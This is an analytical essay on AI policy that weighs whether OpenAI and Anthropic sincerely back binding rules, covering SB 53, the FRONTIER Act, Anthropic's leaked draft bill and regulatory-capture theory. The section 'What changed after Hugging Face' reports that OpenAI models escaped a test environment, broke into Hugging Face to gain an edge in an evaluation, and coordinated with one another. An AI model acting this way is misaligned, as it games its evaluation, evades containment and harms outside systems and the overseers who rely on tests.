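Brockman, however, is OpenAI's president, and he signed its call for an international authority in May 2023. A legislator considering a bill on frontier models may not care whether the money for attack advertisements comes from him or from the company. If OpenAI's lobbyists say they support the bill while Brockman helps pay for a campaign against politicians who sponsor similar bills, the legislator has good reason to wonder which of them to believe.

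## Which binding rules the companies supported, and when

California enacted a law on frontier models a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for rules that would bind them. We can infer a good deal about why a company supports a rule from when it does so. A company may start to support regulation because the new rule is lighter than the one it fought, because a stricter one is coming, or because it has seen new evidence of danger.

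### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models, and Senator Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on their report. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the bill's main requirements. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create biological weapons or evading human control, and how they protect their models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

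SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047. It imposes no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened SB 53 too after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final text dropped them.

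Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's final vote and three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Newsom had vetoed Senator Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, so his signature was far from certain and the endorsement could have made a difference. Anthropic would also have to change little to comply, because it already published most of what the law would require.

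OpenAI had a similar safety policy and could have done the same. Instead, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking for a way around state requirements. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he proposed that California consider a developer compliant once it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not add that the developer would have to keep to what it had signed. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it also had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the US AI Safety Institute. Under its own proposal, OpenAI would therefore have counted as compliant before the legislature had finished writing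 the law.

Lehane's argument for avoiding duplication was reasonable. Describing the same test in three formats does not improve safety, and federal agencies can run tests that need secret information. The final law went a small way towards avoiding duplication by letting the state accept an equally strict federal standard for reporting incidents. But a voluntary federal agreement is a poor substitute for a legal duty. OpenAI had proposed much the same exchange to the White House in March.

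### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

A year after the letter to Newsom, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as measures OpenAI had supported. This overstates OpenAI's support, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI supported that law only after the fight over it had ended. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund Leading the Future, the group campaigning against one of the RAISE Act's sponsors.

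OpenAI supported two bills in Illinois in 2026. One, SB 315, went further than the Californian and New York laws by requiring independent verification of some of what developers disclose. The other would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Companies that expect to pay less for a disaster have less reason to prevent it. More inspection might make up for that, but nobody yet knew how good the inspectors would be. Anthropic, by contrast, had asked California in 2024 to rely mainly on liability.

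By the summer OpenAI was calling its approach to the states "reverse federalism". States would pass laws that mirrored one another, and Congress would turn them into a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) listed a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits as the elements OpenAI considered essential. He warned against requiring more, citing "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would waste developers' time. He also repeated OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047, that states shouldn't be asked to manage national security risks.

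### Testing without permission

OpenAI published its plan for the national standard on 2 June. Khan (2026) went through it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The plan would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, hire an outside auditor every year, and publish reports on severe risks. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

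The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five laboratories each release four frontier models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate twelve on time. The law would let the laboratories release the other eight without a finished evaluation. Khan concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

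Altman was in Washington that week to make the same case in person. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he urged lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists to test models, and to reject proposals that would require federal approval before a launch. President Trump had just signed an order inviting companies to hand over models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. Stanciuc took Altman's visit as an effort to keep the process voluntary, but OpenAI's own document asked for a compulsory evaluation. Altman opposed a government veto, though he had proposed one himself in 2023.

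The order in which Congress acted would matter too. Khan pointed out that nobody had agreed on how to measure loss of control or self-improvement by AI systems, and that the blueprint left CAISI to work this out with the companies whose systems it would test. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but the federal tests might take years to build, and developers would face neither in the meantime.

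Anthropic published a rival plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, eight days after OpenAI's. It said the government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. In an accompanying essay, Amodei worried that early policy was at least a year behind the technology.

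The two companies had nearly swapped positions since 2023. In May of that year Altman had asked for an agency that could refuse permission, and in July Amodei had asked for tests with no clear enforcer. Now Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to refuse permission, while OpenAI wanted it only to inspect.

### What changed after Hugging Face

In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They exploited a security flaw, apparently to find information that would help them in the evaluation. OpenAI staff later said that the models had coordinated with one another on message boards. Within weeks, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal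 work on Astra until it had better security.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for break-ins and theft of confidential information during training and testing, and to set stronger cybersecurity rules for the whole development process. It also wanted companies to warn any organisation whose systems their models had broken into.

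Five weeks earlier, Lehane had been telling states to stick to a short list of common requirements. Now OpenAI was asking one state to add to that list and to regulate what happened inside its laboratories before any release. The Hugging Face incident is the obvious explanation for this request, but it can't explain OpenAI's whole change of position, because the company had already asked for compulsory federal evaluations in June.

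On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules "before it adjourns". Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills that the legislature had already passed:

- **SB 813** sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** requires AI auditors to register and sets rules for their independence.
- **SB 1119** requires chatbot companies to protect children and teenagers, with age checks, parental controls and audits.
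- **AB 1864** makes companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines to make it, follow federal screening standards.

He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", but he didn't say which bills. By his descriptions, only the children's bill puts heavy duties on OpenAI itself. Two of the others mainly regulate auditors, and one regulates the gene-synthesis industry. These may be good laws, and outside audits need somebody to certify the auditors, but OpenAI gave up little by supporting them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 soon afterwards, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

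OpenAI's more significant endorsement came on 15 September, when Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill.

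### How this compares with 2023

| | Altman at the Senate, May 2023 | OpenAI, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | A licence, which an agency could withdraw | None; Altman lobbied against required approvals |
| Government testing | Standards a model must pass before deployment | Compulsory evaluation, with no power to block |
| Outside audits | Independent of both company and agency | Annual, for large developers |
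| Work inside the laboratory | No specific proposal | Monitoring during training and testing, with reports of break-ins |
| Models covered | Future systems approaching AGI | The most capable models now in development |
| Smaller developers | A different framework | Exempt |
| Slowing down | Opposed a six-month pause | Wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop |

The Next Web described the September request as including evaluation "gates" before deployment, which suggests that deployment could be blocked indefinitely. But Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint, which lets the developer deploy once the deadline has passed.

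OpenAI was asking for less regulation than it had in 2023 on the central question of who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the monitoring rule it was asking for would apply at once, to models like Astra, whereas in 2022 and 2023 it had opposed strict rules on the products it was selling and supported them for systems it hadn't built. This change matters a great deal for judging OpenAI's sincerity, because OpenAI said its own new safeguards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", which an insincere company would rather avoid.

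But OpenAI had already paid much of this expense, and the law would impose it on competitors that hadn't. An executive would want this law whether they feared another accident or objected to rivals avoiding the expense.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Larger developers would have greater duties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), and the largest would undergo continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's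 summary. In return, the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

This version licensed auditors and did not require developers to have a licence. But an official who can suspend a model on his own authority has some of the power Altman had wanted for his agency.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, two days after Lehane's endorsement, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a separate bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People close to the talks told reporters that that bill was the only realistic chance before the midterm elections. On 16 September, Everett and Gold judged that even this chance was essentially gone (*Congress'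 AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI in Massachusetts, over a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so the company either objected to something narrower, perhaps the frequency, or had changed its position.

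The FRONTIER Act became stricter that autumn. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, describes a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and blames the lack of progress on committees competing to lead. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill would set up an evaluation regime, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. Neither chamber had voted on it.

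OpenAI endorsed the audits when they were part of a bill that would free it from state rules. The revised bill requires more of developers and no longer frees them from those rules, so OpenAI's position on it will be better evidence of whether the company supports binding rules than its endorsement of the earlier version.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Anthropic too was accused of saying one thing and lobbying for another, after Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological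 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Emergency order by the commerce secretary | Order from a federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed | Registered, but able to certify themselves |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

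Safety advocates objected first to the evaluators. Each developer would choose and pay its own, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and nobody would check whether the evaluators were competent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, even if the technology changed.

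They also thought the court procedure favoured the developer. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If blocking a model would cost $2 billion, and leaving it available carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage from leaving it available would be $10 billion, but the draft would have required the judge to consider only the $2 billion. Because the draft also barred states from acting, Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law.

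Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered in public, and Mowshowitz (2026) replied point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language at lawmakers' request, left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and copied its damage thresholds from Californian law. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

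Mowshowitz accepted that the danger of abuse was real. He wrote that the government could already take a model down in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, but that it had to improvise, which had damaged relations with allies. He wanted it to have a formal power to remove a model at once and argue the case in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also thought the old thresholds had been a compromise with an industry whose position was weaker now that the Hugging Face break-in had given everyone a concrete example. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

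Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research. He traced its weaknesses to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which had left the company mainly concerned with protecting itself. This explains the role for the courts quite well, since a company whose model was taken down without proper procedure may sincerely want a judge involved, even if it also wants strict rules. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the judge should hear about only one kind of harm. In June, Anthropic had called for standards for evaluators and for blocking powers beyond anything then before Congress, but its draft had no such standards and weaker blocking powers than the FRONTIER Act.

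Anthropic's opposition to the state moratorium and early support for SB 53 might have raised an observer's confidence in its sincerity to, say, 75%. If a sincere company had a 30% chance of circulating a draft like this and an insincere one 60%, that confidence would fall to 60%. The observer would still think Anthropic more likely to be sincere than OpenAI, but its lobbyists' drafts need the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

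### Three explanations of OpenAI's turn

The best argument that OpenAI meant what it said in 2026 is that it gave a new reason. In 2025 Altman had said only that he had learned more about how the world works. In 2026 the company could point to models that had broken into another firm's computers, and it asked for a rule aimed at that kind of accident. It also kept asking for binding rules while the White House preferred a voluntary process.

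The charge that OpenAI wanted a moat also returned. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring would push costs onto "smaller upstarts". While resisting state rules in 2025, OpenAI had itself told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often couldn't. Lehane answered that the requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out startups and small developers. SB 53's main duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the upstarts would be exempt from them unless a later law lowered the limit. Kimura also allowed that the safeguards might be both necessary and good for OpenAI.

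Khan made a better version of the objection. The blueprint promised to spare startups but didn't set a threshold or say who would pay for the audits, so a growing company would face what she called a "tollbooth" when it entered the frontier tier. She also worried about CAISI developing its tests together with the laboratories, which setting a threshold would not prevent.

Those who doubt OpenAI's sincerity can cite its timing. It asked Congress to act before adjourning, when Congress was very unlikely to, and it endorsed the four Californian bills after the legislature had passed them. It was also in trouble over Hugging Face, which gave it a reason to want to look responsible. Senator Hawley, who had questioned Altman in 2023, was planning an investigation and called the company's conduct "reckless". But OpenAI had named particular bills and provisions this time, which makes a later retreat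 easier to spot than it was after Altman's testimony.

By the earlier invented figures, an observer who had followed OpenAI up to May 2025 would have given it a 16% chance of supporting a strong, binding bill. If a company willing to support one had a 70% chance of backing the FRONTIER Act's audits in September 2026, and an unwilling company under that much pressure had a 35% chance, OpenAI's support for the audits raises the estimate to about 28%. The estimate would rise further if OpenAI had backed the emergency power to suspend models, since it had spent June asking Congress for evaluations that couldn't stop a release.

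Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in early December, again raises the 2023 question of whether the companies would support binding rules. The bill would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. If OpenAI endorsed it, the company would be reversing its position of six months earlier at a time when licensing had serious sponsors, but if OpenAI opposed it, the company could no longer say that it was waiting for Washington to act.

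## Whether the motive matters if the rule is good

If OpenAI endorsed the MONITOR Act, people would argue about why, but the law would restrain the company just as much whatever its reasons. Some strategists conclude that advocates should judge a bill by its text and ignore motives. Others reply that the text keeps changing after a company endorses it, and that the company's motives help predict what its lobbyists will try to change.

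### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how people with different motives come to support the same rule. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He hoped to save the country money by teaching regulators economics, but found that many already knew it and that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this to Sunday alcohol bans, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. Regulators also liked the bans because they were easy to administer.

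The bootleggers made money because people kept drinking, so the Baptists got less than they wanted. AI licensing might work out better for safety advocates. A leading laboratory could profit from a rule that shut out competitors even if the rule also made its own models safer, so its profit wouldn't show that the rule had failed.

Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to Altman's 2023 testimony. The R Street Institute, which cast safety advocates as the Baptists, accepted that such alliances "need not be cynical", since people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. It still expected the resulting rules to burden smaller firms most. That depends on the bill, since a law with a high threshold can put nearly all its costs on the largest companies. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), noted that scholars had used his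 theory to explain everything from antitrust to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Because the theory fits so many laws, it isn't much help in identifying the bad ones.

Motives may matter just as little among a bill's opponents. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) looked at three writers (including Ball) who wanted targeted rules on catastrophic risk but opposed SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act. He called them intellectually honest, but thought their objections, such as that terms were vague or enforcers overstretched, would apply to almost any law, so acting on them would leave the country with none. A legislator who hears the same objections from OpenAI can therefore assess them without knowing whether the company is sincere.

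### Whether captured rules would reduce the risk

Some people on LessWrong thought even captured regulation might make the world safer. In 2023 a contributor predicted in *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* that companies would pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid certifying them again, citing Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent. One commenter replied that regulatory capture was real, "but even that would limit the number of companies developing advanced AI". Another thought licences for large training runs would slow development, particularly if they kept small companies away from the frontier.

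A third commenter said of the Boeing example that regulation had made air travel extremely safe, even though Boeing may have had too much influence over its regulator. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks captured regulators are useless. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and a strategist who fears extinction doesn't expect a chance to learn from an AI catastrophe.

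Whether fewer companies would mean less risk depends on which ones remain. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A rule that leaves only three companies lowers this to about 6%. But if the three leaders have a 5% chance each and the other seven, whose models are weaker, have only 0.2% each, the combined chance is about 15.5%, and removing the seven lowers it only to 14.3%. Kokotajlo had a similar worry about a "selective pause" that would spare the big laboratories.

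Fewer rivals might also allow the leaders to be more careful. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written before the 2023 hearings, described a scenario in which a single team had a clear lead and could study safety at its own pace, releasing nothing until it was confident. But a licence that kept out startups wouldn't give any laboratory such a lead, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would presumably all qualify and still be racing one another.

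The timing of the delay also matters. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, objected that people whom AI might have saved could die during a delay. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he thought a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by at least that much. Kokotajlo expected it to improve the odds by more than ten percentage points. A captured rule would mostly delay companies that were further from AGI, so it would have much less of this benefit.

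### The danger of a few favoured companies

In reply to the commenter who welcomed a limit on the number of companies, another wrote that leaving advanced AI to a few of them was "guaranteed to make for normal dystopian outcomes", and that accepting this because of a speculative risk of extinction was "just religion". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, developed the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if AI really became as dangerous as safety advocates feared, controls on the models themselves might backfire by dividing power so unequally that society might not survive.

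Safety strategists can't easily dismiss this argument, because it starts from their own premise. If a model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, the only company allowed to own it has a weapon nobody else has. But publishing the model would give the same weapon to criminals. Which is worse depends on whether defenders with the model could stop attackers who also had it, and nobody knows this for a model that doesn't exist yet.

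Richard Ngo worried that the rules the most pessimistic people wanted might lead to totalitarianism, or leave alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to governments that would handle it worse than companies. He quoted another researcher, Scott Garrabrant: "If you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up." On this view, if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so they should avoid drastic acts that would do harm if they were wrong. Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would count against operating on a patient who was likely to die without surgery. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because he expected AGI itself to make totalitarianism more likely.

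Some rules restrain leading companies without adding to this danger. A law that makes them publish their test results doesn't keep anyone else out, whereas a licensing agency that turns challengers away leaves the existing companies with more power. So a strategist can take Howard's warning seriously and still support disclosure laws, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

### What a company's motive predicts

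Bills are long and congressional staff have little time, so a theory about a company's motive helps them decide where to look, though a careful reader can find a weak clause without one. If the company wants protection from competitors, staff should look at the exemptions for small developers. If its support is only talk, they should look at the penalties and at who can stop a release. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for compulsory federal evaluations, while Altman lobbied against required approvals. An advocate who took seriously the possibility that this support was only talk would have checked at once what would happen under the proposal if an evaluation was late.

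Anthropic's leaked bill also had two problems that were not obvious from the principles the company had published in June. Hashim points out that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to either the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator picked by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

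Motive also helps to predict whether support will last. Altman stopped supporting licensing once the Senate turned against it. Amodei has been more persistent. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei had again publicly asked the federal government to regulate all frontier companies, although his proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". An open letter takes little effort to write, so this is weaker evidence of persistence than his opposition to the state moratorium at a time when the White House supported the moratorium.

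The most important disagreement is about whether a weak rule makes a stronger one less likely. Yandle thought regulation was hard to reform because its supporters had made political sacrifices for it and would defend it. But he expected chances for reform when technology changed or new information appeared, and both happen often in AI. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post by a writer who wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, suggests that weak rules may get politicians used to regulating AI, or may let them say they have already dealt with it. The post cites a 1983 meta-analysis that found mixed evidence on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

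Suppose a strong law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and has a 30% chance of passing eventually. A weak law would lower the risk by 2 points and could pass now. Waiting for the strong law would lower the risk by 3 points on average. If passing the weak law first reduced the strong law's chances to 15%, the average would be 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2, or 3.2 points, so advocates should accept the weak law. If it reduced them to 5%, the average would be 2.4 points, and they should wait. The two options are equal if the strong law's chances fall to 12.5%.

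If a weak law passes first, a company that sincerely wanted regulation might help to pass a strong one later, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would cite the weak law as proof that the matter was settled. Preemption makes waiting for a strong law look better, because a weak federal law that overrides state law removes other routes to one. Hashim's main fear about Anthropic's bill was that it could shut out stronger regulation just when the summer's accidents had made it politically possible. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, told him that if Congress was going to override many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

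By contrast, advocates gave up little by supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither bill was competing with a stronger one. Salib made a similar case for RAISE in June 2025, when the United States had no laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk and he expected no federal one soon. New York's governor signed a weaker version of RAISE six months later, and Congress still hasn't passed a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

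### What strategists did about it

| Reading | What it recommends | What could go wrong if the reading is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Draft rules with the companies | The companies weaken the text before anyone else sees it |
| Capture | Exempt small developers, and let outsiders write the standards | Small developers of dangerous models escape the rules |
| Cheap talk | Build support elsewhere, and hold executives to their words | Advocates alienate companies that would have helped |

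The Astral Codex Ten essay gave one reason to cooperate with AI companies: a campaign to shame them would do most damage to those capable of feeling shame. Senator Wiener negotiated with Anthropic over SB 1047 and got Amodei's qualified approval, but the governor did not sign the bill. Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate rules. Its leaked AI bill reflected poorly on this strategy. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive", and within days it promised changes. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said a new draft would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Outsiders got that concession only because somebody had leaked the text, so advocates who draft with a company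 should insist on publishing early versions.

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (August 2024), Arnold and Toner urged people who feared catastrophe and people who worked on AI's present harms to stop feuding and promote policies they both wanted. The best evidence for this approach came the following summer, when governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate dropped it. An attorney general could oppose the moratorium to protect a state law that had nothing to do with extinction. But such a coalition is much easier to unite against a federal ban than behind a particular safety bill.

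Members of a broad coalition also add their own demands. Tabarrok argued that fear of AI could help pass rules that safety advocates never wanted, and noted that senators at one 2023 hearing had asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. His main precedent was the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970s American law whose procedures now obstruct wind and solar farms. A commenter, tlevin, replied that Tabarrok would have to show that such failures outnumber successes like the Clean Air Act. Another, Mjreard, argued that safety advocates compete with selfish interest groups for influence, and that if the advocates withdrew, Congress would still regulate AI, but without their ideas.

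The original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, exempted small developers by applying only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training. Salib observed that very few startups have that much to spend, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The exemption didn't win over the startup founders who opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom complained that small models might be dangerous too. But SB 53, which also spares smaller companies its main duties, became law. A LessWrong contributor warned in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* that regulators may favour big laboratories over small groups of safety researchers, a problem that exemptions also help with.

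In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compiled executives' own words to support the case for licensing. Its *Support for Licensing* (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that "licensure is common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts", such as air travel and drug manufacturing, and Microsoft's endorsement of a new regulator. It also cites a poll in which 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, so its case didn't rest only on the companies' statements. Two former OpenAI employees later used Altman's testimony against the company over SB 1047. Neither effort led OpenAI to support a licensing law. The MONITOR Act gives advocates a better opportunity, because they can now compare the old quotations with the text of a bill.

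Some of these strategies make sense under more than one reading of the executives' motives. Sincere executives lose little if advocates also find other allies or exempt small developers. But an advocate who drafts a bill privately with a company and has no other supporters depends heavily on having judged the company correctly.

### Relying on promises in the meantime

Whether executives are sincere also affects how much weight to put on their voluntary commitments. Their promises can reduce risk while Congress debates if they are sincere, but otherwise may mainly help them argue that a law is unnecessary.

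According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the 15 companies that had signed the White House commitments by September 2023 intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Advocates can quote this to show that the companies expected regulation. But it also means a weak law could free a company from a stronger promise. Suppose a company has promised to let outside experts test its models before release, and Congress then requires it only to publish a summary of its own tests. The company could say that the law now covers testing and stop inviting the experts.

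Legislators can avoid this by stating that the law sets a minimum and by making companies answerable for the safety promises they publish. Anthropic accepted something close to the second measure in its first letter on SB 1047. A company could still respond by promising less. The first White House commitments were already narrow in that they covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time.
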